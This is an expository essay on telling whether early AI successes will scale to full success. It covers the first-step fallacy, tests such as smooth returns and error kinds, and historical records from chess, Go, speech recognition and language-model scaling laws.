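# How to judge whether early progress in AI is on a path to full success

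## The question and three proposed tests

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to make machines do things that require thought when people do them, such as playing chess or translating a text. Since the field began in the 1950s, its researchers have mostly found a method that solves a simple version of a problem and then tried to extend it. Sometimes this works, as it did in chess, where the weak programs of the 1950s led to programs that no human player can beat. Other methods that had looked just as good fell well short of their builders' goals, after years of work and a good deal of public money. It is hard to tell whether a method will succeed while the work is still going on, and many disputes about AI, old and recent, are about this question.

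The recent disputes mostly concern neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes a result to the next layer. Training sets these weights. The program works through examples and, after each batch, adjusts its weights slightly to bring its output closer to the right one. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is an early and much-debated example. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Symbolic AI, the older approach, represents knowledge as explicit symbols and rules that people write.

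### The first-step fallacy

Someone who calls a result "a first step" claims both that a machine has done something new and that further work of the same sort will reach the goal. The first claim is usually easy to check, but people often give no argument for the second. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel gave the name "first-step fallacy" to the mistake of treating a limited early success as sufficient reason to expect that the same approach will reach the final goal.

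Commenting on a meeting of AI researchers in 1966, Bar-Hillel objected that people who had got a computer to do something a little assumed that getting it to do it well was only a matter of technical skill. He thought the step from nothing to a little was much smaller than the step from a little to doing it well. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), thought this too generous to the researchers. He held that they could claim even an easy first step only if they had reason to believe that more steps like it would eventually reach the goal. He found no such reason in the programs he had examined, which might be steps in the wrong direction. In 2012 he described the fallacy as the belief that researchers have been inching along a continuum with AI at its end, so that "any improvement in our programs no matter how trivial counts as progress". His brother Stuart,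 an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

More time and money will help if Bar-Hillel's complaint applies, but not if Dreyfus's does. Dreyfus (1965) had already described both possibilities in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Slowing progress might resemble the approach to the speed of light, where each gain takes more energy than the last, or it might mean that researchers had reached a gap their method could not cross.

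In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell brought the argument up to the era of neural networks. She calls it a fallacy to assume that narrow intelligence, meaning skill at one kind of task, lies on a continuum with general intelligence. Her examples are IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and GPT-3, each of which people had greeted as a step towards something much broader. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, a 2021 workshop report that summarises a talk she gave, puts the assumption more simply, as the idea that progress in a particular domain is ultimately progress towards AI that works in all of them. She expects common sense to be the obstacle. That is a reason to doubt the continuum, but it doesn't prove that there is none. In 2021 Mitchell treated it as an open question whether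 more layers and more training data would bring understanding or whether something more fundamental was missing.

Some of her readers thought GPT-3 was a bad example. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data and tasks with little. But he thought it was misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given the importance of few-shot learning. In few-shot learning, a user puts a few worked examples of a new task into the model's input, and the model can often continue correctly without further training. This is a better reply than pointing to high scores, because critics in the 1960s had complained that each program worked only on its own specialty, and few-shot learning partly addresses that limitation.

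A forum post, *Review of “Why AI is Harder Than We Think”*, contains a bolder version. Using an admittedly crude count of tasks, the reviewer estimates chess at 0.001% of general intelligence and GPT-3 at 1%, and notes that 1% is closer to 100% than to 0.001% in orders of magnitude. But placing both systems on one percentage scale assumes the continuum that is in dispute. The reviewer still accepts that the first-step fallacy is real, and suspects that researchers expect a steady rate of progress when they should expect diminishing returns.

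### Why the warning does not settle cases

A sceptic could have issued Bar-Hillel's warning against nearly every method in the history of AI, including the ones that worked. Two cases that Dreyfus reviewed in 1965 show this. In chess, a group at Los Alamos had by 1956 written a program that could beat a beginner on a reduced board. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In October 1960 a ten-year-old novice took 35 moves to beat the program that Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw. In translation, researchers had a mechanical dictionary working by 1954, and they made so much progress in the first year that many of them believed a usable system was close. Five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years. Bar-Hillel concluded that the many problems solved so far were the simplest,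 and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

Up to 1965, chess and machine translation followed the same course of quick success, large promises and a stall. Chess programmers kept relying on search through possible moves, on much faster machines, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat the world champion, thirty years later than Simon had predicted. The translation programs of the 1950s, built on dictionaries and grammar, led to no comparable success. Mitchell notes that deep neural networks powered machine translation's later great advance. Since early success and disappointment preceded both the mastery of chess and the failure of the 1950s approach to translation, a test is useful only if it would have given different answers for the two.

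Dreyfus had such a test in mind, and he applied it to chess. He argued that a human player first notices the promising part of the board, because the rest of the position stays at the edge of his attention and influences what he sees, and then starts counting out moves. A program, he said, can only count out moves, and the number of continuations grows exponentially. He concluded that chess beyond a modest level needed a kind of awareness that digital computers lacked. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, called Dreyfus's account of why machines could play checkers but not chess a muddle, and objected that being unable to imagine how an algorithm could work is no reason to believe that none exists. Papert was right about chess. The optimists of the time might have applied the same reasoning to obstacles they could not imagine.

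### The goal comes first

Whether a method is on the path to success depends on the goal. Searching through moves led to mastery of chess. The forum reviewer adds that the techniques carried over "easily" to other problems with the same tree-like form, which is how the company DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to the more widely applicable MuZero. Whether these techniques also lead toward general intelligence is a separate question, and their success in chess doesn't settle it.

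If researchers can choose the goal after seeing the result, no method can fail. Dreyfus found Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, doing something close to this. Minsky had criticised earlier programs for being narrow. When his own students' programs also turned out to be narrow, he wrote that this did not show a lack of progress toward generality, because the programs were steps toward ways of handling knowledge. Loosely named benchmarks cause a similar problem. By 2021 machines had outscored the measured human level on benchmarks with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in their titles, and the press ran headlines saying that computers were getting better than people at reading. The machines had beaten the benchmarks without learning to read as people do. Mitchell points out that the benchmarks tested only very limited versions of the abilities they were named for,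 and that a system could often score well by using statistical shortcuts in the data.

Simon's chess prediction was overconfident, but he set a good example by naming in advance an event that anyone could recognise. He also gave a deadline. He was right that the event would happen but wrong about when, which shows why the deadline should be scored separately.

### Three tests

The smooth-returns test checks whether performance keeps rising predictably as developers add compute, data or effort, so that earlier measurements would have forecast later ones reasonably well. For language models, researchers have fitted curves to this relationship and call them scaling laws. Progress can pass this test and still never reach the goal, just as a body under constant thrust gains speed predictably but never reaches the speed of light.

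The error-kind test concerns the mistakes a system still makes. A method passes if these are the kind it has been removing all along, and fails if fixing them requires something the method lacks. The expert systems of the 1980s, which applied rules taken from human specialists, clearly fail. Mitchell explains that they broke down in unfamiliar situations because the specialists who wrote the rules also relied on common sense that the programs didn't include.

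Lakatos's test, named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, applies to a whole research programme, meaning a series of theories or systems that people build over years around the same central commitments. The test is whether the programme keeps predicting new facts that observers then confirm, or whether its defenders only patch its failures. Dreyfus made a complaint of this sort about the General Problem Solver, a program that Newell and Simon hoped would reproduce human reasoning. A human subject once went back and corrected an earlier move, which the program had no way to do. Newell and Simon suggested adding a little hindsight, and Dreyfus compared them to the ancient astronomers who saved their theory by adding epicycles.

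### What a pass is worth

A test result is evidence, and evidence moves the odds without closing the case. An example with invented numbers shows by how much. Suppose that 20% of promising methods eventually reach their goal. Suppose also that 80% of those pass some test at an early stage, and that 40% of the methods that never reach the goal pass it too. For a hundred methods this gives:

| | Reach the goal | Never reach it | Total |
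|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the test | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Fail the test | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 48 methods that pass, 16 succeed, so a pass raises the chance of success from 20% to 33%. Of the 52 that fail the test, 4 succeed, so a fail lowers the chance to about 8%. The same calculation is quicker in odds. Before the test, the odds of success are 1 to 4. A pass multiplies them by 80/40, to 1 to 2, so the method is still twice as likely to fall short as to succeed. A fail multiplies them by 20/60, to 1 to 12.

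The 32 methods that pass the test but never reach full success are false passes, and the 4 that fail it but do reach full success are false fails. One false pass was Herbert Gelernter's prediction in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. He based it on the quick success of his program, which had proved theorems of school geometry. By 1965 Dreyfus had called the prediction totally discredited. Dreyfus's judgement on chess is an example of a false fail.

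The strength of a test depends on the ratio between the pass rate of methods that eventually succeed and the pass rate of those that eventually fail. If nearly all methods in both groups pass, the ratio is close to one and a pass is almost no evidence of eventual success. Early success is a test of this kind. Hardly anyone spends years on a method that did not work at first, so the methods that later failed passed this test about as often as those that later succeeded.

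If the tests were independent, passing two in the example would bring the odds to even, and passing three would bring them to 2 to 1. But the smooth-returns test and the error-kind test often draw on the same run of falling error counts, so multiplying their ratios in full would count some of the evidence twice.

A worse difficulty is that the pass rates have to be estimated from past cases, and there are few. Suppose we know of five methods that failed, two of which had passed the test. The observed pass rate is 40%, as in the example, but with only five cases the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 85%. A pass would raise the chance of success from 20% to 79% if the true rate were at the low end of that interval, but would lower it slightly, to 19%, if the rate were at the high end.

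The cases are also not independent, since methods and people move from one project to the next, and it is not always clear how to score them. The perceptron, a simple learning machine that Frank Rosenblatt demonstrated in 1958, did well on easy problems, but its performance deteriorated rapidly on harder ones. Dreyfus called the enthusiasm for it "a perfect illustration of the first step fallacy", though in a note he left open the possibility that a sufficiently complex neural network could learn. Today's neural networks descend from the perceptron. It therefore counts as a failure if the method is the perceptron of 1958, but as the start of a success if the method is neural networks and the goal is, say, recognising speech. In a list of five or ten cases, reclassifying this one would noticeably change the ratio of successes to failures.

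## Performance records over decades: chess, Go and speech recognition

For decades, people have scored chess and Go programs by ratings and speech recognisers by error rates. These scores suit the smooth-returns test because we now know what followed the early part of each curve. But nobody controlled the inputs. Machines got faster while programmers improved their methods and collected more data, so each curve shows the combined effect of these changes.

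### Search depth in chess

A chess program looks ahead through the possible moves and evaluates the positions it reaches, for instance by counting pieces. A shallow search can miss a trap that lies just beyond its last ply (one player's turn), but searching deeper takes much more computation. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives an example in which each player has ten possible moves, so looking four plies ahead takes 10,000 evaluations and looking six plies ahead takes a million. Real programs skip many branches. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) cites an estimate that searching one more level takes about six times the speed.

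Dreyfus had pointed to this growth without any measurement of how much playing strength each level would buy.

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories measured how much stronger a chess machine becomes when it searches deeper. He had Belle, which he had built with Joe Condon, play against itself, with one side searching a ply deeper than the other. Chess strength is measured by Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts the score, so a player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76%. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) lists the results. In 1982, over 100 games at depths of three to eight plies, each extra ply added 246 Elo points on average, and the gain did not shrink with depth. Condon and Thompson played another 300 games in 1983, at four to nine plies, and found a gain of 217 points per ply, with a slight hint of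 shrinking from six plies onwards. Grace gives about 200 points per level for ratings between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that.

Each match had only 20 games, which is very few. A score of 15 out of 20 corresponds to a gap of about 190 points, but by Heinz's formula the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 40 points to 480. Heinz estimated that it would take at least 1,000 games per match to detect diminishing returns, and he then played that many. His program was Fritz 6, a strong commercial one, and he ran seven matches of 1,050 to 3,000 games each. Four of them show the pattern:

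| Depths compared | Deeper side won | Drawn | Deeper side lost | Rating gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 plies | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 7 and 6 plies | 55% | 36% | 10% | 169 |
| 9 and 8 plies | 44% | 45% | 11% | 118 |
| 12 and 11 plies | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

The returns diminish, though gradually. The deeper side hardly lost more often as depth increased, but it turned fewer games into wins.

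Someone in 1980 could have estimated how much faster a machine must be to gain 600 points. Each level added 200 points and took six times the compute, so gaining three levels would take a machine 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 times as fast, or about eight doublings. Deep Blue's engineers planned more cautiously. They expected 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, so 600 points would take a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings.

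By 1980 Belle could examine 160,000 positions per second, according to the Computer History Museum's *Brute Force vs Knowledge*. Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million. That is 1,250 times as many, or slightly more than ten doublings. At sixfold per level, it is enough for four more levels. The best programs of 1980 played at a rating of about 2,000, so 200 points per level predicts about 2,800 for a machine as fast as Deep Blue. The engineers' rule predicts about 2,600. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882, in 2014. The curve would therefore have put such a machine between a strong grandmaster and a world champion.

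The forecast was more accurate than its method justified. Belle searched eight plies at its first championship in 1978, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 1983, This Bell Labs Computer Was the First Machine*. In Heinz's matches, the next four plies, from eight to twelve, added 118, 112, 101 and 84 points. The total is 415, about half of the 800 that the rule of thumb gives. Those matches used a different program, Fritz, and it is unclear how well rating gaps from self-play carry over to other opponents, but depth alone probably would not have been enough. Better programming must have supplied much of the rest. Thompson and colleagues cite a test in which a modern chess program, limited to the speed of a 1994 personal computer, would have matched Kasparov.

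The longer record is also smooth. Thompson and colleagues collected 31 data points on chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in compute was associated with 242 more rating points, so steady gains took exponentially more compute. Compute accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings. Grace puts progress at around fifty points a year over four decades, steady from the 1960s until about 2008. At that rate, a program rated 2,000 in 1980 would reach 2,800 in 1996. At the forty points a year shown in a 1994 chart by L. Stephen Coles, it would reach 2,800 in 2000. Simon had no comparable record to base his deadline on.

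Chess therefore passes the smooth-returns test, and its steady progress was useful evidence that programs would eventually beat the champion. It helped that progress and the goal were both measured by rating. Beating the champion meant reaching the champion's rating, so a forecaster only had to extend the trend line to that level.

### The same search in Go

After each player has made one move, chess allows 400 possible positions and Go about 130,000. Without pruning, each move multiplies the number of positions by about 20 in chess and 360 in Go. At that rate, three more moves multiply the work by 8,000 in chess and about 47 million in Go. Searching deeper also helps less if the program can't tell who is ahead where the search stops. Counting pieces gives a passable answer in chess, but Go stones are all alike, and it may take many more moves to settle which groups survive.

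The results were correspondingly poor. Until 2000 the winner of the Ing Cup, a yearly computer Go tournament, played young trainee professionals, who gave it extra stones at the start as a handicap. The handicap programs needed to win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but didn't change over another three-year period. Grace puts the average improvement at slightly under one stone a year. In 1997, the year of Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might be a hundred years before a computer beat humans at Go.

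Monte Carlo tree search, which programmers introduced in 2006, gave better returns than earlier kinds of search. It estimates how good a position is by playing many partly random games, called playouts, from that position to the end, and it runs more playouts on the moves that have done well so far. It therefore needs no hand-written rule for judging who is ahead. A program using it soon reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small nine-by-nine board. In a 2008 experiment, two such programs gained around 100 Elo points from each doubling of compute, with the gain shrinking as the doublings went on. Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly found the same pattern in 2011 for their program Pachi. Multiplying its compute by six added around 260 points in the middle of the range, as much as an extra level of search adds in chess, and considerably less towards the top.

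The 2008 experiment also compared a strong program, MoGo, with a weak one, FatMan. To start at equal strength, MoGo needed 64 playouts per move and FatMan needed 1,024, sixteen times as many. Both then had fairly smooth curves, so a smooth curve doesn't show that the method is good.

AlphaGo kept the Monte Carlo search and added neural networks that had learned from games to judge positions and suggest moves. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in history, 4–1 a year later. Thompson and colleagues estimate that it used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Greater computing power therefore also contributed to its success, and the match alone can't show how much was due to that and how much to the learned judgement.

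Thompson and colleagues plotted Go ratings against compute and found a gain of 246 points per tenfold increase, almost exactly the figure for chess. The fit is much looser in Go, however. Compute explains 49% of the variation in Go ratings, compared with 88% in chess, and programs typically fall nearly 400 points from the fitted line, compared with 180 in chess. The Go data include programs built on different principles, from before Monte Carlo search to AlphaGo and its successors. The slope therefore describes how the whole field improved as compute grew, and running a 1990s program on faster machines could not have produced the same gains.

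Whether returns are smooth therefore depends on both the method and the task. Chess-style search passes the test in chess and does badly in Go, and both results are correct. Hut's forecast was wrong because he was predicting when computers would win, while the poor results of the 1990s were evidence only about the programs of that decade. Monte Carlo search is harder to judge because its progress was slowing before AlphaGo, but it was also part of AlphaGo, the program that won.

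### The plateau in speech recognition

A speech recogniser's word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran evaluations in which competing systems transcribed the same recordings. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* reproduces NIST's chart, which begins in 1988 and separates careful reading aloud from harder material such as conversation.

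Robert Fortner's essay *Rest in Peas* (2010) describes how speech recognition improved and then stalled, and declares the field dead. Recognisers got 90% of words wrong in 1993, fewer than half two years later, and about 20% in 2001. A forecaster who extended these rough figures would have expected machines to reach the human error rate, which Fortner puts as low as 2%, in about 2013. Instead, accuracy stuck at 80%. Fortner wrote that adding data or computing power "made no difference", and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University checked again in 2006 and found nothing changed. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, moved its money elsewhere. Fortner concluded that the approach of the previous two decades had hit a dead end, because statistics about sounds and words don't carry enough information without an understanding of meaning.

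Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*, a reply from the industry, compared this to calling aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't fly to the moon. That is a fair defence of speech recognition as a product, but it doesn't answer Fortner's claim about the trend, since he was asking whether recognisers would reach human accuracy.

The flat line for telephone speech in the second half of the 2000s partly reflects a lack of official scores. Fortner gives 2002 as the last year in which NIST tested conversational speech, but NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* lists tests on telephone conversations as late as October 2004. The evaluations it lists from 2005 to 2009 were of meetings.

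More data was still helping in some cases. Grace describes two studies of broadcast news, from 2000 and 2002, in which errors fell by equal steps each time the training data was multiplied by the same factor. These returns were smooth but very poor. In 2003 the speech researcher Roger K. Moore extended such curves to zero errors and estimated that getting there would take between 600,000 and 10 million hours of recorded speech, which is 68 to more than 1,000 years of uninterrupted sound. A method can therefore pass the smooth-returns test even when its own curve shows that reaching the goal would take an impractical amount of data.

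Speech recognisers of this period used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of small sound units with a probability for each step from one to the next. They used Gaussian mixtures, which are combinations of bell curves, to judge how well a slice of sound fitted each unit. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, kept the Markov model but replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network with many layers, a kind then coming back into favour. The word error rate on a set of recorded phone calls fell from 27.4% to 18.5%, a reduction of about a third. The training data was a little over 300 hours of speech, according to a companion paper by Seide, Li and colleagues (2011), *Feature engineering in context-dependent deep neural networks for conversational speech transcription*.

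The 18.5% error rate, which is an accuracy of 81.5%, should not be compared with the 80% that Fortner had called a dead end, because the recordings were different. The relevant comparison is between the two systems on the same calls. Many people were slow to notice the advance. In 2012 Moore still thought that error rates in conversational speech were levelling off somewhere between 20% and 50%, and in December 2013 Grace, relying partly on him, listed machine learning as an area of steeply diminishing progress in percentage accuracy. By 2017 AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence on AI progress, had added a warning that this was out of date. Course slides from Johns Hopkins University (2020) chart error rates on Switchboard, a standard collection of telephone conversations, and show stagnation in the 2000s followed by a fall labelled "Deep learning". The lecturer, who started in the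 field in 2001, remembers a "really bad age" with no applications and no breakthroughs.

The plateau wrongly suggested that speech recognition as a field was failing. Anyone who had closed the laboratories in 2010 because of it would have missed the biggest improvement in a decade, which came a year later.

Whether it was also a false fail for the older method depends on how broadly the method is defined. If the method was Gaussian mixtures, the verdict looks correct. They had done most of what they could with realistic resources, and a different component immediately did much better on the same recordings. This isn't proven, because nobody trained Gaussian mixtures on a million hours of speech, but Moore's extrapolation makes it hard to believe they would have caught up. If the method was statistical recognition in general, learning from recordings without being taught grammar or meaning,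 the verdict was wrong. The 2011 system was still statistical, and it eliminated a third of the errors without the understanding of language that Fortner thought necessary. He was right that something was missing but misjudged what it was. A flat curve can't show what is missing, because it looks the same whether the obstacle is one replaceable part or the whole approach.

### Inputs that moved together

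Grace attributes about half of the progress in chess to hardware, while Thompson and colleagues find that compute explains 88% of the variation in ratings. The two figures measure different things. The 88% measures how closely ratings followed compute, not how an unchanged program would have performed on a faster machine. Computers and chess programs improved over the same decades, so a line fitted to compute alone also attributes to compute any software gains that rose in step with it.

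Thompson and colleagues write as if compute caused the improvement, but they base this on tests that engineers ran in each field, such as letting a weather model run for twice as long to see whether the forecast improves. They say that their historical statistics couldn't establish causation. Whether compute caused the improvement matters for a forecast once one input stops growing. If half of the fifty points a year in chess came from software, a halt in either hardware growth or new software ideas would have halved the pace.

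Grace warns that the problems people report on may be the ones that progressed unusually fast or slowly, and recommends giving more weight to problems that someone singled out before the progress happened. Chess meets that standard, since Simon named it in 1957. But Grace also expects performance that is easy to measure to improve faster than performance that is not, particularly when researchers use the measure to guide their work. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) summarises studies across computer science and finds that better algorithms have typically contributed about as much as better hardware, but that progress was uneven and some areas stagnated.

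Chess, Go and speech recognition all eventually succeeded, so their records help estimate how often successful efforts pass the smooth-returns test. The value of a pass as evidence depends on the ratio of that rate to the rate at which unsuccessful efforts pass, which these records do little to establish. Records of failure are harder to find, partly because people stop keeping them. Microsoft's research laboratory began its first project, MindNet, in 1991 to work out which sense of a word is meant in a sentence. Its builders started with a dictionary and, when that wasn't enough, added encyclopedias and other texts. Microsoft shelved MindNet in 2005 without having met the goal, and the project doesn't appear among the curves in Grace's survey.

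## Experiments that measure returns to data and computing power

Controlled experiments can separate the effects of inputs that changed together in the historical records. Researchers train one kind of model several times with different amounts of data or compute and fit a curve to the results. They use the curve to predict the result of a larger run, then carry out that run and check the prediction. Unlike the records of chess and speech, this controlled version of the smooth-returns test produces results before anyone knows whether the method will reach its goal.

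### Learning curves at Bell Laboratories

In the early 1990s, training one neural network on a large collection of examples could take weeks, and researchers had many more designs than they could train. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, warned against choosing among designs by training each one on a small part of the collection, because the best design at 10,000 examples may no longer be the best beyond 15,000. They proposed training each design on several small samples of different sizes and extrapolating its learning curve, which plots error against the number of training examples.

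They assumed that the error on new examples falls towards a limit, and that the part above the limit shrinks as a power law, so multiplying the number of training examples by a fixed factor always divides that part by another fixed factor. The error on the training examples starts below the limit and rises towards it. In the simplest case the limit lies halfway between the two errors, so researchers can estimate it long before either error reaches it.

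The most practical trial involved networks that read handwritten digits. The group had enlarged an existing network, LeNet, and had to decide whether to spend three weeks training the new version on all 60,000 digits. They predicted from three smaller runs that the new network's error would be less than half that of the old one. They then trained it on the full set, and the measured error agreed well with the prediction.

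The floor depended on both the design and the task. More data could bring the error down to the floor but no further, though a different design might have a lower floor. Harder tasks had higher floors, and the error fell towards them more slowly. Theory predicted that the exponent, which sets how fast the error falls, would be between 1/2 and 1, and the measurements matched this prediction. Halving the error above the floor takes twice as many examples if the exponent is 1, and four times as many if it is 1/2.

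### The scaling laws

According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Hestness and colleagues (2017) found that neural networks with many layers often improve predictably with size, data and compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, measured this for models that predict text. The models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and the training data ranged from 22 million to 23 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

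Their measure was loss, which is how far a model's predictions are from the data. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. At a loss of 6, the right token typically got a probability of about 1 in 400, and at a loss of 3, about 1 in 20.

Loss followed a power law in each input, as long as the other inputs weren't holding the model back:

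| Input | Exponent | Fall in loss when the input doubles | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | about 9,000 times |
| Training tokens | 0.095 | 6% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | about 1 million times |

Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The shape of the network had little effect on the loss, even when the ratio of width to depth varied by a factor of 40. On other kinds of text, such as books and Wikipedia, the loss was higher by a roughly constant amount and fell along with the loss on the training text, so the improvement was not limited to one collection of web pages.

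Kaplan and colleagues wrongly concluded from these curves that developers should spend most new compute on larger models. With 100 times the compute, a developer following their advice would make the model about 29 times larger and use about 3.5 times as much data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow equally, by ten times each in this example. They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That is 20 tokens per parameter, compared with one or two for GPT-3 and another large model, Gopher.

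*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the disagreement to the way Kaplan and colleagues extrapolated from the early part of training, which favoured large models trained briefly. Their curves were still smooth. Returns can be regular even when the method wastes part of the budget, as they were for the weak Go program FatMan.

### The formula and its floor

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one formula:

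L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss of the trained model, N is its number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. The other five symbols are constants that researchers estimate by fitting the formula to many runs. A/N^a is the penalty for a model too small to represent everything in the data, and B/D^b is the penalty for training on too little text. A and B set the size of these penalties, while a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

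E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited data, because text is partly unpredictable. After "she put the cup on the", the next word may be "table" or "shelf", and even someone who knew English perfectly couldn't tell which one the writer chose. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted power laws without this term, though they noted that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero.

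The published constants contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI recovered 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. Its confidence intervals were so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed that a badly scaled setting had made the fitting program stop too early. The corrected fit gives about 20 tokens per parameter and agrees with the two other methods in the original paper.

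For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the two fits give:

| | Floor (E) | Size penalty | Data penalty | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.693 | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.92 |
| Corrected fit | 1.817 | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two fits predict similar losses but imply different amounts of room for improvement. The predicted loss is 0.23 above the floor in the original fit and 0.16 above it in the corrected one, so the correction removed almost a third of the apparent room. The floor is an extrapolation to infinity from models of limited size, and nobody has observed it directly.

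Later work supports the practical advice more than the use of the formula for forecasting. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) disturbed the method in various ways and found that its guidance on balancing size and data held up. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested whether the formula, fitted to smaller runs, could predict the loss of larger ones. It concluded that the formula "is not a great predictive model" and performed worse as the gap in compute between the fitted and predicted runs grew. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, adds that choices in training and curve fitting can change the conclusions, and that many papers omit details needed to repeat the work.

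It is also unclear how much can be inferred about the task from a smooth curve. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes small two-layer networks of the same general type as GPT-3, trained to predict the next step of a random walk on a set of randomly connected points. The data contained no language and no power laws, but the loss still fell as a power law. If this kind of training gives smooth curves on such different material, methods that will never reach a given goal may pass the smooth-returns test nearly as often as those that will. The curve also can't show whether lower loss brings the abilities people want.

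### What the next improvement costs

The figure of a million in the table above follows from the small exponent. If loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, halving the loss means multiplying compute by a factor k for which k^−0.05 = 1/2. So k = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or 1,048,576.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord called the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". He noted that each step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 70 times as much compute as the one before. With an exponent of 0.05, 70 times the compute lowers the loss by about 19%. Ord remarks that in most fields, needing so much more input for each visible improvement would count as proof that an approach was scaling badly.

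Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, compare language models with Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling. In Monte Carlo methods, error falls as the square root of the effort (an exponent of 0.5), so cutting it tenfold takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already find difficult. At an exponent of 0.1, which they treat as the optimistic case for language models, the same cut takes 10^10 times the resources, and at 0.05 it takes 10^20. Coveney and Succi conclude that raising these models to the reliability that science requires is "intractable by any reasonable measure".

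Despite their title, they accept that progress continues, since the exponents are still positive. They consider whether scaling will hit a wall a comparatively marginal question, because the returns are already too small to sustain. They suspect that the cause is how the networks learn. In their account, much of the networks' learning power comes from turning inputs with a bell-shaped distribution into outputs with many extreme values, which take far more data to estimate accurately. This mechanism is plausible, but they call it a "likely candidate" and don't measure it.

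Their arithmetic is right, but they treat loss as the rate of mistakes. Much of a language model's loss comes from writers' free choices, such as whether to put "large" or "big". A system could answer every scientific question correctly and still be unable to predict those choices. Cutting Chinchilla's predicted loss tenfold would bring it to about 0.2, but on the corrected fit no amount of compute takes it below 1.8. The 10^20 figure is therefore an estimate of the compute needed for a reduction that may be impossible, and that a reliable scientific assistant wouldn't need.

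The part of the loss above the floor is a better target. On the corrected fit, with model size and data growing together, halving that part takes about 50 times the compute, and cutting it tenfold takes about 400,000 times. The original constants give about 90 times and 3 million times. These increases are still enormous, and they are uncertain because they depend on the estimated floor, but they are at least thirteen orders of magnitude below 10^20. Coveney and Succi say the Chinchilla results are essentially the same as the 2020 laws. Both do show diminishing returns, but they differ in how much compute an improvement requires.

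### Moving the curve

Developers can also get better results by improving their algorithms instead of using more compute. Ord cites estimates by Epoch AI that training compute has grown fourfold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result to about a third each year. Combined, these increase effective compute about twelvefold a year. At that rate, a millionfold increase takes about five and a half years, compared with ten years from growth in training compute alone.

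Ord replies that better algorithms reduce the compute needed at the start without changing the exponent. If halving the loss took a million times as much compute before a year of algorithmic progress, it still does afterwards, but from a starting point one third as large. That is a sound reply to the claim that algorithms have abolished diminishing returns. But a threefold improvement every year compounds, and over a decade it would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 59,000. A forecast depends on how long compute and algorithmic efficiency can both keep growing, which can't be determined from the scaling laws.

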